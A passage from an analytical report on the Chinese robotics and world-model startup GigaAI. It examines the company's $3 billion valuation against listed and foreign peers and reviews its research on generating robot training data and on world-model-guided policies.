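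The sum understates GigaAI's value in one respect. The company also makes robots and the policies that run them, so it could sell plenty of robots even if world models turned out to be unnecessary. It would then be a robot maker with strong competition, and investors would probably value it differently, but it would still be worth something.

### How much revenue would $3 billion need?

A common check on a valuation is to divide it by yearly revenue, but GigaAI has not published its revenue or the rest of its accounts. The JRJ item says that revenue, gross margin, losses and cash use are undisclosed, and that ordinary financial multiples can't easily explain the valuation. The item is machine-written, which makes it poor evidence for this claim, but other coverage is consistent with it. Dou, 周 and Gasgoo report the company's funding and name its customers or orders, but none gives a revenue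 figure.

The absence isn't suspicious in itself. Private companies in China file an annual report with the authorities, but they can choose to keep revenue and profit out of public view. The public can look up only basic details such as the company's legal form, registered capital and managers. Investors in the private rounds will have seen much more.

The calculation can still run backwards, from the valuation to the revenue it implies:

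| Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue | Revenue implied by $3 billion | In yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $300 million | About 2 billion |
| 30 times | $100 million | About 680 million |
| 100 times | $30 million | About 200 million |

The valuations of two AI companies that raised money in the same half-year give some indication of where fast-growing businesses fall on this scale. Higgsfield (2026), which runs a platform for making AI videos and images, announced a $5.4 billion valuation and annualised revenue of $700 million, a multiple of 7.7. Modal's multiple was just under 16. For a $3 billion valuation, GigaAI would need revenue of about $390 million at Higgsfield's multiple or $190 million at Modal's. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the past year's revenue and makes the multiple look lower.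 Both companies sell software or computing over the internet, which can expand faster than production of humanoid robots.

Even the revenue in the bottom row of the table would be hard to reach. The agreement for 1,000 industrial robots works out at about 333 a year, so it would have to bring in roughly $90,000 per robot to produce $30 million a year by itself. GigaAI has other products and customers, so it doesn't have to reach that figure with one contract. To be valued at 30 times revenue, it would need about 680 million yuan a year, one and a half times what the Xiamen image-recognition company earned in 2025, thirteen years after its founding.

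If GigaAI files a public application under Chapter 18C, readers may be able to estimate its revenue multiple before they reach the accounts, based on whether it applies as a pre-commercial company. A pre-commercial application at $3 billion would mean a multiple above 90 if the original dividing line of HK$250 million in revenue (about $32 million) still applies.

### Redemption rights

Investors in Chinese startups often negotiate a redemption right, which lets them make the company, or sometimes its founders, buy back their shares. The right usually applies if the company has not listed by an agreed date, and the price is typically the original investment plus interest. For a hypothetical 100 million yuan investment with 8% simple annual interest and a four-year deadline, the company would owe 132 million yuan if it missed the date.

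This makes a risky share more like a loan for the investor, with a chance of a large profit if the company does well. It can also make listing a necessity for the company, which has usually spent the money on salaries and equipment by the time the deadline arrives. A startup that could not list will have difficulty finding new investors to replace that money.

极豪科技 (Jihao Technology), a Tianjin company that sells fingerprint sensors for phones, applied to list in Hong Kong in mid-2026 under this kind of pressure. Economic Information Daily (经济参考报, 2026) reviewed its prospectus in *连亏三年负债高企 极豪科技冲刺港股IPO*. Revenue grew from 208 million yuan in 2023 to 469 million in 2025, and the net loss shrank from 92 million to 14 million. But the company's liabilities of 854 million yuan far exceeded its assets of 265 million, leaving net liabilities of 589 million.

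Most of that gap came from the redeemable preferred shares that Jihao had sold in several private rounds. Under international accounting rules, a company that may have to buy back its own shares records the obligation as a debt. Any increase in that debt during the year counts as a loss. Without that loss and the cost of paying staff in shares, Jihao would have reported a profit of 20 million yuan for 2025.

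A successful listing ends the obligation by converting the debt into ordinary share capital, so the balance sheet recovers with no cash changing hands. If Jihao withdraws its application or the exchange rejects it, the redemption terms take effect again, and the company had only 125 million yuan in cash at the end of 2025. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to go ahead even if the market is weak and the price is low.

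Nobody has published the terms of GigaAI's funding rounds, so it is unknown whether its investors have redemption rights. They may well have them, since such rights are common in China and many of the shareholders are state-linked funds. But redemption rights would not explain the talk of listing in 2026 well. Redemption deadlines usually fall several years after an investment, and GigaAI raised most of its money between March and June of that year. The investors from 2023 and 2024 could have earlier deadlines, but they invested well under 100 million yuan in total, which the company could probably repay from the 3.5 billion yuan it raised that spring.

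Redemption rights would matter more if the listing slipped by several years, or if GigaAI spent the money quickly and had to ask the same investors for more. They would also affect how to interpret the $3 billion valuation, because an investor who can get the money back with interest takes less risk at that price than someone who buys ordinary shares on the exchange and can only exit by selling them. A Hong Kong prospectus has to describe earlier investors' special rights and the price each investor paid, so GigaAI's application should disclose both.

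## Whether GigaAI would be the first and most valuable of its kind

Huang claims that GigaAI would be the first world-model startup anywhere to go public and the most valuable one in China. Both claims depend on which companies count as world-model startups. The term could cover only companies whose main product is a world model, or it could include any company that sells models of physical space or software that controls robots or cars.

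Huang apparently meant something close to the narrow one, since 凤凰网科技 reports that his claim about the valuation covers only startups that focus on world models.

### First to go public

On the broad definition, GigaAI would not be the first, because similar companies have been listing in Hong Kong since 2023. UBTech, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots, listed there in December 2023. Horizon Robotics, where Huang once led visual perception, followed in October 2024. Gasgoo's *Seer Robotics officially lists on HKEX, becoming first "robot brain" stock* (2026) reports that Seer listed on 24 June 2026. *Momenta IPO* (Popa, 2026) reports that by 29 June the self-driving company Momenta had opened a Hong Kong offering of up to $752 million at a valuation of nearly $9 billion.

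These companies sell robots, chips, controllers or driving software, so Huang could fairly reply that he meant a different kind of company. That reply would be harder to defend for 51World and Manycore.

51World, a Beijing company founded in 2015, makes digital twins, which are 3D computer copies of real places such as city districts, industrial parks and water systems. It listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. Pandaily's *Beijing's "First Physical AI Stock" Goes Public* (2025) reports that the shares sold for HK$30.50 in the offering, opened at HK$35 and had reached HK$37.78 by late morning, a gain of 24%. At that price the company was worth about $1.98 billion.

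51Sim is the part of 51World that resembles GigaAI. It tests driving software in simulation and generates training data for cars and robots. Zhang and colleagues might classify some of this work as world modeling, since they count certain physics simulators as world models. But 51Sim was small when 51World listed. Pandaily notes that the digital-twin platform, 51Aes, had brought in more than 79% of revenue in each of the previous three and a half years.

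That has changed quickly. The broker Guosen Securities put 51World's revenue for the first half of 2026 at 124 million yuan, 130% more than a year earlier, in a November analysis carried by the finance portal 中金在线 (*国信证券：五一视界(06651)受益智驾与具身需求高景气 51Sim打开增长空间*, 2026). 51Sim contributed 51 million yuan, or 41% of that, over six times its revenue in the first half of 2025. If 51Sim overtakes the digital-twin business, 51World will be a company that mainly sells simulation and has been public since 2025. A strict reader could still object that a simulator built from 3D graphics and physical modelling is different from a model that learns to predict.

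Manycore, the Hangzhou design-software company, has the better claim by name, since Gordon (2026), in *Manycore, the first of the Hangzhou ‘Little Dragons’ to go public*, describes the AI programs it is betting on as "world models". Its chairman, Victor Huang, disagrees with GigaAI's main approach. He told Gordon that he doesn't believe a model can learn the rules of the physical world from video, however much it is trained on, and he expects Manycore's collection of almost 500 million 3D assets to work better.

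However, Manycore earns most of its money from subscriptions to Kujiale, a program for designing interiors. 中金在线's *股价从高点回撤超八成 “杭州六小龙”第一股押注物理AI面临考验* (2026) reports first-half revenue of 405 million yuan, of which new AI applications and products supplied 31 million, or 8%. Orders for SpatialVerse, the platform that produces 3D training data for robots, came to only 6.8 million yuan. Manycore also said it planned to move from generating static spaces to interactive ones. A model that can generate a furnished room but can't show what happens when a robot pushes a chair doesn't meet the definition that Hou and colleagues apply in robotics.

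The most recent prices in the table below come from two brief market reports. 中金在线's *港股异动* (2026) puts 51World at HK$52.05 on 21 October, and 新浪网's *群核科技盘中跌超10%，被列为物理AI标的并发布联名3D相机* (2026) puts Manycore at HK$3.315 on 16 November.

| | 51World | Manycore |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong debut | 30 December 2025 | 17 April 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$30.50 | HK$7.62 |
| First day | HK$37.78 in late morning (up 24%) | HK$18.60 at the close (up 144%) |
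| Highest price | HK$147 | HK$48.50 |
| Autumn price | HK$52.05 (21 October) | HK$3.315 (16 November) |
| Autumn price against the offer | 71% higher | 56% lower |
| Full-year revenue | 287 million yuan (2024) | 820 million yuan (2025) |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 124 million yuan | 405 million yuan |

The comparison assumes that Manycore has not split its shares since the summer. A split would lower the price of each share without reducing the total value of a shareholder's stake.

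Neither company had a world model as its main product when it listed, so neither disproves Huang's claim under the narrow definition. But a world model may not be GigaAI's main product either. National Business Daily described it in September as a company in embodied foundation models and general-purpose robots, The Standard used similar words in July, and the orders it has announced are for robots. GigaAI has not published a breakdown of its sales. If most of its revenue comes from robots, it is a robot maker that develops world models, much as Manycore is a design-software company that develops them.

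Huang could avoid this by defining the group by research instead of sales. GigaAI has published papers on world models since 2023, whereas 51World and Manycore came to the subject from digital twins and interior design. Under that definition, his claim is reasonable because neither company's listing counts against it. It is still a forecast, though, and GigaAI can't control whether a rival lists sooner.

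The press also gives this sort of title freely to companies listed in Hong Kong. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it called 51World the first "physical AI" stock, Manycore the first "spatial intelligence" stock and Seer Robotics the first "robot brain" stock. Each title is accurate within its category, which had no earlier member. "First world-model stock" would be a fourth such title. Investors who bought the three earlier stocks have had very different results.

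### Most valuable in China

On the narrow definition, GigaAI's closest Chinese rival with a reported valuation is Psibot, the Shanghai company that Dina describes as betting on world models. Psibot was valued at $1.48 billion, about half of GigaAI's $3 billion.

That lead depends on the July round. If the investors had withdrawn, GigaAI would still have its April valuation of about $1.5 billion, almost level with Psibot's.

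On the broad definition, several Chinese companies had already reached or passed $3 billion. Momenta's offer price valued it at about three times that. Galbot, a Beijing robot maker also founded in 2023, reportedly reached $3 billion in December 2025, seven months before Huang's interview. It trains the models that control its robots largely on simulated data, so it competes with GigaAI on technology as well as for customers. GigaAI would overtake others, including EngineAI, the humanoid maker that filed confidentially in June. Dina gives EngineAI's last valuation as $1.5 billion.

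51World is no longer a startup in the usual sense, but it is a useful comparison because its price is public. On 3 July it arranged to sell 5.47 million new shares at HK$73.20, as 中金在线's *五一视界(06651.HK)拟配售546.56万股 净筹3.95亿港元* (2026) reports. With about 419 million shares after the sale, the company was worth

419 million × HK$73.20 ≈ HK$30.7 billion

or about $3.9 billion. By 21 October its market value had fallen to about $2.8 billion. In mid-November, Guosen put the company at 14 times its forecast revenue for 2027, which works out at about $3.2 billion.

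By then investors valued 51World and GigaAI almost equally. They had published accounts for 51World, but its valuation relied heavily on growth that had yet to happen. Guosen forecasts revenue of 756 million yuan for 2026, so 51World would need about 632 million in the second half, five times its first-half revenue. That jump is large but possible, because the company usually records revenue when customers accept finished projects, mostly late in the year, and in September it had more than 200 million yuan of orders for a new embodied-AI business. Still, investors were valuing 51World at about 29 times its forecast 2026 revenue. At the same multiple, GigaAI would need about 700 million yuan of revenue that year to justify its valuation.

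### GigaAI beside the foreign startups

Huang limited his claim about value to China. Outside China, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs fit the narrow definition at least as well as GigaAI does, and both appear to be worth more. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that World Labs was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $5 billion, and the company announced $1 billion in new funding the following month. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, or about $4.5 billion after it.

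The other companies in the table fit only the broad definition. Physical Intelligence, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley, develops AI that controls other makers' robots. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of the company's latest funding talks and gives figures for Skild AI, which builds software that helps robots learn. Genesis AI of Paris makes both a robot and the model that runs it. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) covers its November round.

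| Company | Started | Valuation | Date and status | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaAI | 2023 | $3 billion | July 2026, "nearly complete" | Not published |
| World Labs | 2024 | About $5 billion | January 2026, talks | No known figure |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | About $4.5 billion | March 2026, completed | No known figure |
| Physical Intelligence | 2024 | About $20 billion | October 2026, talks | None yet, according to Bloomberg's sources |
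| Skild AI | 2023 | $14 billion | January 2026 | Annualised revenue above $100 million in September 2026 |
| Genesis AI | 2024 | $3.5 billion | November 2026, completed | No known figure |

The figures for World Labs and AMI Labs date from early 2026, and later funding could have raised them.

GigaAI has published no revenue figures, which is common in this group. The most expensive company in the table reportedly has no revenue. Skild is the only one with a revenue figure, and its January valuation was about 140 times the annualised revenue it had reached by September. At that multiple, GigaAI would need about $21 million in annual revenue to be valued at $3 billion. The comparison suggests that $3 billion was an ordinary price for a company of this kind in 2026, but it doesn't show whether the whole group was overpriced.

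Genesis is probably the closest match for GigaAI. It builds a robot, a control model and a simulator, and plans to start in factories and warehouses. It also pays more than 100 workers to record demonstrations for its training data while wearing sensor gloves and headset cameras. Its valuation was 17% above GigaAI's, but it had already completed the round, which raised $500 million, and named Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse as the lead investors. GigaAI has not disclosed the amount of its own round or any investors in it.

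Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October. It wrote at the time that construction, surgery and warehouse work would each require "an entire company", so it leaves those applications to others. GigaAI builds the robots itself, which gives it something to sell sooner but also brings factory and repair costs that a software company can avoid. An investor might well pay more for the software company for that reason, even before it has any sales.

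### Did GigaAI start before Li and LeCun?

Huang also said in July that his startup was developing this technology before Li and LeCun. If he meant their companies, the dates support him. GigaAI was founded in 2023 and published its first driving world model, *DriveDreamer*, that September. Li started World Labs in 2024, and LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company.

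If he meant the two researchers themselves, he was wrong. Li co-authored *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (Haber and colleagues, 2018) five years before GigaAI existed. The paper describes a simulated agent that learns by playing with objects. One of the agent's neural networks, which the paper calls a "world-model", predicts the consequences of its actions. A second predicts how wrong the first will be, and the agent seeks out situations where it expects large errors because it can learn the most from them.

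LeCun's own plan, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, was published in June 2022. It proposes a machine built around a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the machine can choose the one that best meets its objectives. His group at Meta then built models based on this plan. In June 2025, the group used one of them, V-JEPA 2, to plan the movements of real robot arms, several months before GigaAI published GigaWorld-0, its generator of robot training data.

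GigaAI wasn't the first startup in its original market either. Wayve, a self-driving company in London, announced a driving world model called GAIA-1 in June 2023, about three months before *DriveDreamer* appeared. Huang's company was earlier than the two famous startups, but he was starting from work other people had already published.

### What falling shares did to the comparison

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The listed companies most like GigaAI had already lost much of their value by then.

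51World's shares closed at HK$144 on 8 June, close to their peak, and its market value briefly passed HK$60 billion that day, according to 中华网's *物理AI龙头五一视界盘中市值突破600亿港元* (2026). Less than four weeks later, the company sold new shares at HK$73.20, about half that closing price. A headline on the Hong Kong broadcaster Now's stock page, *06651 五一視界 個股報價*, puts the discount at 12%, so the shares had been trading at about HK$83 before the sale.

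The timing suggests that the end of share restrictions was one cause. Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months, and large investors who commit to buy before an offering opens usually have to hold their shares for the same period. For 51World, those six months ended on 30 June, so the shares available for trading may have increased just as early buyers had large profits to take.

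Manycore fell further. The public had applied for 1,591 times the shares available to them, and by the third day of trading the price was more than six times the offer price. On 30 July it touched HK$7.40, below the offer price. The small number of shares available to trade probably exaggerated both the rise and the fall. Gordon reports that Manycore sought up to HK$1.02 billion, which at HK$7.62 a share is about 134 million shares, or roughly 8% of the company. When so few shares can be traded, a burst of enthusiasm raises the price a long way, and the price may not reflect what most holders think the company is worth.

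Both companies' shares then fell in the autumn. 51World's last close before its shares jumped on 20 October was HK$40.90, 44% below its July sale price. Manycore's record low was still HK$7.40 in early September, according to 中金在线. 智通财经's *港股异动* (2026) reports that the shares were at HK$3.76 by 11 November, even after gaining more than 45% in three days, so they must have dropped to about HK$2.60. Unless the shares were split, that is a further fall of about two-thirds in roughly two months. Likely reasons include the general retreat from AI shares, Manycore's slow growth, and its own six-month mark, which passed in mid-October.

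Both rebounds followed news from other companies. 51World rose by about a quarter during trading on 20 October, as the chipmaker Nvidia opened a conference in Berlin. 智通财经 pointed to Apple's control system for humanoid robots and a new robotics model from Google DeepMind in its account of Manycore's November rally. Horizon Robotics, UBTech and the sensor maker Hesai also rose on 10 November, according to 东方财富网's *物理AI概念港股走强 群核科技涨近30%* (2026). Manycore then fell 10% on 16 November. Traders seem to treat these companies as one bet on physical AI, so GigaAI's price at listing could depend heavily on what Nvidia or Google announces that month.

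Private investors' interest is harder to measure. In *China's New AI Gold Rush*, Osawa reports that Hongyuan Lu, a recent doctoral graduate, found no interest when he approached investors about a world-model startup. A year later, "world model" had become a buzz phrase in China and his research was attracting attention. In late November, ITBear科技资讯's *世界模型降温之际 WorldX完成5000万元天使轮融资* described a funding boom in the first half of 2026 and cooler interest in the second.

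The article gives that description in a single sentence, without funding totals, and its other details complicate it. WorldX, the startup it covers, was founded only in the summer and had about 20 employees, yet it raised 50 million yuan and expected to seek more money soon. Investors may have become less interested in large rounds while still making small bets, but one small round isn't enough to tell.

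Private valuations of robot AI companies abroad held up or rose. In late October, Physical Intelligence was negotiating a round that would nearly double its valuation from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Genesis completed its round on 17 November, but its talks had begun by July, so the investors may have agreed on a price before the worst of the autumn. Neither round is much evidence of demand for a Chinese company in Hong Kong, where buyers can compare GigaAI directly with 51World and Manycore.

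A rough calculation shows what that comparison could do to the $3 billion. If GigaAI's value had followed 51World's share price from the July sale to 21 October, it would have fallen to

$3 billion × 52.05 / 73.20 ≈ $2.1 billion

If it had followed Manycore's from 30 July to 16 November, it would have fallen to

$3 billion × 3.315 / 7.40 ≈ $1.3 billion

The second figure is about HK$10.5 billion, just above the HK$10 billion that Hong Kong originally required of a pre-commercial company under Chapter 18C. GigaAI is younger than either company and may be growing much faster, so its value need not track theirs. But a private valuation stays fixed between funding rounds, and GigaAI has announced no new price since July.

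## World models that generate training data for robots

GigaAI's earliest argument for using world models in robotics is that they can generate training data that would otherwise have to come from real robots.

### The shortage of robot demonstrations

Developers train most robot policies on demonstrations, which they usually collect by teleoperation. A person steers a real robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and joint positions. Each moment of the recording pairs what the robot saw with what it did, so a policy can learn from it directly. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* describes teleoperation as the industry standard of the past two or three years, but also as expensive, inefficient and hard to transfer.

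*具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻琰 [Yu Yan], 2026) reports current Chinese prices from a November event in Shanghai. An hour of teleoperated data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, and an hour from portable devices that need no robot costs 100 to 200 yuan. Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said at the event that first-person video can cost as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour to record, plus about the same amount to process.

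钛媒体's *世界模型变天了* (2026) quotes the same price for real-robot data. It puts the existing stock of usable data at around a million hours and the need, as leading companies estimate it, at around 100 million. Huang told Yicai Global in October that world models must first reach at least one million hours of action data to take another step forward. At the quoted rates, that would cost:

| Kind of data | Price per hour | One million hours |
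|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | 500–1,000 yuan | 500 million–1 billion yuan ($74–148 million) |
| Portable devices | 100–200 yuan | 100–200 million yuan |
| First-person video, including processing | 80–100 yuan | 80–100 million yuan |

GigaAI raised 3.5 billion yuan in the spring of 2026, enough to cover even the top row. It could not afford 100 million hours of teleoperation, which would cost 50 to 100 billion yuan, or 2.5 to 5 times the valuation it hopes for.

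The labour is also manageable at the lower figure. A robot that people operate for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, records at most 2,400 hours, so about 420 robots could record a million hours in a year. Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* describes training sites in Shanghai and Beijing with nearly 100 data-collection robots each, and cites a count of more than 50 humanoid data centres running or planned across China by the end of 2025.

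Varied recordings are harder to buy. According to 喻琰, collection teams make more money by recording as much as possible in one place, while model developers want different tasks, movements and surroundings. *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem and reports keeping at most 50 demonstrations of each task to remove near-repeats. The better argument for generated data is therefore that it can make a small set of recordings more varied, which is also what GigaAI has tested most.

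### The origin in DriveDreamer

GigaAI first tried the idea on cars. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained *DriveDreamer* on 700 clips from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Each clip lasts about 20 seconds, so the set covers less than four hours of driving, filmed by six cameras. The model accepted a lane map, boxes around other road users, driving actions and a text prompt that set the weather or the time of day.

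One purpose of DriveDreamer's images was to train software that finds other vehicles in camera images. People normally have to draw a box around every car in the training images. DriveDreamer starts with the boxes and generates a street scene that fits them, so each image comes with its labels.

Wang and colleagues generated images for about 4,000 traffic layouts and added them to the real images. They trained two detectors with and without the generated images and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. One detector improved from 30.2 to 30.9 and the other from 32.8 to 35.8. The first gain is small enough that it might not appear if the training were repeated.

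The layouts came from the real recordings, so DriveDreamer only had to generate a convincing street around cars whose positions were given. The test did not use the part of the model that predicts how a scene responds to driving.

### How GigaAI turns footage into demonstrations

A robot demonstration needs actions as well as images, so it is harder to generate than a labelled street scene. *GigaBrain-0*, from October 2025, describes a policy trained partly on the output of a generator called GigaWorld. *GigaWorld-0*, published a month later, describes the generator in detail. GigaWorld uses several methods, which differ in how much of the demonstration they generate.

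The most conservative method changes only the look of real footage. Suppose GigaAI has a recording of an arm pushing a white cup across a wooden table. Software estimates the distance to every point in each frame and traces the edges of the objects. A diffusion model then renders a new video that fits those distances and edges, while a text prompt changes the materials, colours and lighting. GigaAI makes about ten versions of each clip. The cup may now be blue and the table steel, but the arm moves as before, so the recorded actions still match the images.

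GigaWorld also re-renders simulated footage in a realistic style. Engineers build a scene in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and calculate the robot arm's movements. Policies trained on the raw images often fail on real camera images because the simulated ones look artificial. Simulation gives the engineers more freedom, since they can put a cup anywhere and change its mass or friction.

GigaWorld-0 can also build such scenes from photographs. A vision-language model estimates each object's friction coefficient from images of it, so whether the cup tips over depends on that estimate.

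A third method moves the viewpoint. The model shifts the image to a new camera position and fills in whatever the original camera could not see. GigaAI treats the robot's base as having moved too, so it has to recalculate the arm's position while keeping the gripper at the same place in the room:

new gripper pose = (new base pose)⁻¹ × old base pose × old gripper pose

The two gripper poses are relative to the base. If the gripper is 50 cm in front of the base and the base moves 10 cm forward, the gripper must be 40 cm in front of the base to stay in the same place. Nobody had matching footage from both viewpoints to train on, so Ye and colleagues warped each video to a new viewpoint and back. This damages the picture, and the model learns to restore the original.

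The fourth method replaces human hands in video with robot arms. It uses EgoDex, a public collection of first-person videos that includes the 3D positions of people's wrists. Software masks the hands and treats each wrist position as a target for the gripper. It then calculates the joint angles needed to reach the target, and the diffusion model adds the arm to the scene.

The last method invents the whole movement. GigaWorld-0's base model takes a single image and a written instruction and generates 61 frames of video. From the same picture of a kitchen counter, it can show an arm putting a plate in the sink or a bowl. No robot performed either movement, so there are no recorded actions. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, has to infer them:

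joint angles over time = f(video)

The network first removes everything but the arm from the picture, so that the background doesn't affect its estimates, and then estimates the positions of 12 joints and two grippers. Ye and colleagues tested it on real recordings of unfamiliar tasks. Their plots show estimates that closely match the true angles, but they gave no average error. A generated video has no true angles to compare the estimates with.

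The model predicts what happens after an instruction only in this last method. In the others, the movement comes from a robot, a simulator or a person, and GigaWorld's role is closer to video editing.

Speed also matters, because ordinary video diffusion models can take tens of minutes to generate a few hundred frames. GigaAI reports a speed-up of more than 50 times, mostly from cutting dozens of noise-removal steps to one. Neither paper gives the cost of an hour of generated data, which a buyer would want to compare with 500 to 1,000 yuan.

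### What the GigaBrain-0 experiments found

Ye and colleagues compared GigaBrain-0 with π0, a 2024 policy from Physical Intelligence, on six tasks. They used two robots, the AgiBot G1 and a pair of AgileX PiPER arms, and trained both policies further on the same human demonstrations, between 100 and 489 for each task. GigaBrain-0 had the higher success rate on all six tasks, leading by 30 percentage points at folding laundry and by 10 each at preparing paper towels, moving boxes and moving laundry baskets. The other two tasks were making juice and clearing a table.

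These results are weak evidence of the effect of generated data, because the two policies differ in several ways. GigaBrain-0 also uses depth data and generates intermediate steps before it acts. Ye and colleagues credit depth sensing for its precision with laundry and towels, and the intermediate steps for its performance on longer tasks.

GigaBrain-0's training data included 1,182 hours of GigaAI's own recordings of real robots, as well as public robot data and demonstrations for each task. The abstract of *GigaWorld-0* nevertheless describes GigaBrain-0's gains as coming "without any real-world interaction during training".

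Three further experiments isolate the effect of the generated data much better. In each, Ye and colleagues started with just 50 real demonstrations that all had the same limitation, and mixed in generated ones. They varied α, the probability that a training example came from the generated set. At α = 0.9, a batch of 128 examples contains about 115 generated and 13 real. Every policy trained for 20,000 steps, so those with more generated data were not trained for longer.

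| | Clothing colour | Object position | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Folding laundry | Clearing a table | Clearing a table |
| 50 real demonstrations | White garments only | One layout | One viewpoint |
| Generated data | Real footage with a new look | Simulation made realistic | Real footage from new angles |
| Test | 10 garments, 5 attempts each | 10 layouts, 5 attempts each | 9 viewpoints, 5 attempts each |
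| Without generated data | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| With generated data | Nearly 70% at α = 0.5, above 80% at 0.9 | Above 90% at α = 0.75 | Above 80% at α = 0.9 |

This is good evidence that re-rendered footage helps a policy handle changes that were absent from the real demonstrations. The smaller differences are less certain. With 50 attempts, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the improvement from nearly 70% to above 80% in the laundry test could be due to chance.

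Recording more real folds might have worked as well and been cheaper. If one fold takes two minutes, recording 50 more folds of each of the nine other garments would take 15 hours. At the quoted rates, that would cost 7,500 to 15,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company with GigaAI's funding. For the savings to matter, generated data would have to reduce costs across thousands of tasks, which the experiments don't test.

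They also do not test the most ambitious method, which is to train a policy on freely generated video with inferred actions. All three instead use movements that a robot performed or a simulator calculated.

### Does the policy inherit the generator's mistakes?

The main objection to generated data is that a policy will learn whatever physics appears in the generated videos, including errors. Suppose the model generates a video in which an arm pushes a cup near the rim and the cup slides upright instead of tipping over. The inverse dynamics model correctly infers that the arm pushed near the rim. The policy then learns to move cups this way and knocks over real ones.

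GigaAI filters the videos using software that scores each one for consistent geometry, agreement between camera views, agreement with the instruction and physical plausibility. The combined score determines whether a video is used for general training, used for training on a particular task, or discarded.

The filter should catch a cup that melts or passes through the gripper. It is much less likely to catch the sliding cup, because a cup pushed near the rim does slide if the table is slippery enough. The video is possible but wrong for that particular table, and a filter that uses only pixels can't detect the error. Neither paper reports how many videos the filter rejected or compares policies trained with and without it.

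Re-rendering has a milder version of the same problem. When GigaWorld turns a wooden table into a steel one, a cup on it still slides as it did on wood. This hardly matters for folding a shirt, since a blue shirt folds like a white one of the same cloth. It would matter more for tasks that depend on grip or weight, which the three experiments did not test.

GigaWorld-0's scores for physical realism give some reason for concern. Ye and colleagues compared it with four other video models on DreamGen Bench, a test for robot video. GigaWorld-0 had the lowest physical realism score in two of the three scenarios and the second lowest in the other. The gaps were mostly small, and two of the other models were far larger. Still, the scores don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that GigaWorld-0 is state of the art in physical plausibility.

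Other world models shared this weakness, and it persisted after 2025. In November 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested 16 leading world models and found that they still fell short in understanding physical laws and cause and effect, 钛媒体 reports.

Generated data can still be useful despite these problems. Later practice on a real robot can correct a policy trained on some wrong examples. The success rates above are for real robots, so any errors in the re-rendered footage did not prevent the policies from working. The objection applies most strongly to the method that GigaAI has tested least.

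### The rival answer: filming people

Other developers train on large amounts of video that people record while they work, rather than on generated data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a garment worker whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera on her head. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video within two years from as many as 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each.

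Demand is also growing quickly. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American supplier of robot training data asked the video-analysis company Twelve Labs to process at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) covers Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to film themselves and whose customers include three frontier AI labs.

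These volumes are far above Huang's million hours, but before raw video can serve as action data, someone has to cut it into tasks, describe them and work out how the hands moved. Estimates of that cost vary widely. Li's figures imply 80 to 100 yuan an hour in total. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed expert's estimate of 500 to 700 yuan for preparation, plus about 100 for filming, which would make human video about as expensive as teleoperation. 易 reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the higher estimate probably covers unusually detailed work for particular customers.

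Human video has an advantage over generated video because its physics is real. When a person pushes a cup too near the top, it falls over. But a camera doesn't record how hard the person pushed, and a five-fingered hand moves differently from a gripper. Generated video can show the intended robot from the start, but its physics may be wrong.

Training on human video has shown encouraging results. 钛媒体 reports that adding it raised a policy's success rate at picking up and placing objects without specific training from 12% to 54%. The policy came from the Chinese robot maker Galaxea. Nvidia pre-trained its GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Robot recordings may still be necessary. EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, another project that reported gains from human video, also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further robot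 training.

GigaAI uses both approaches, and its method for replacing human hands with robot arms in video needs footage of people. In the training data for GigaBrain-0.7, its August 2026 policy, Ye and colleagues count 20,536 hours from real robots, 11,114 from people using hand-held or head-worn devices, and 4,153 from a world model. The generated data made up about 12% of the total, and it too started from real recordings. In an experiment without generated data, adding human recordings to 3,000 hours of robot data improved the policy, and the gain persisted after training for specific tasks.

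## World models that guide a robot's actions

Besides using world models to generate training data, GigaAI builds them into its robot policies, and has tried two designs. In GigaBrain-0.5M* and GigaBrain-0.7, a separate world model supplies predictions to a vision-language-action model (VLA). GigaWorld-Policy is a world-action model (WAM), in which a single network learns both to predict and to act.

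### RAMP: predictions as an extra input

GigaBrain-0.5M*, from February 2026, came with a training method called RAMP, which Wang, Li and colleagues describe in *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026). It has four stages, and GigaAI can repeat the last two as often as it likes:

1. GigaAI trains a world model on about 4,000 hours of real robot recordings. The model predicts what the cameras will show 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps ahead. It also predicts a value, which estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task.
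2. GigaAI trains the policy on demonstrations, with the world model's predictions as extra inputs.
3. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble.
4. Both models train further on the attempts and the corrections.

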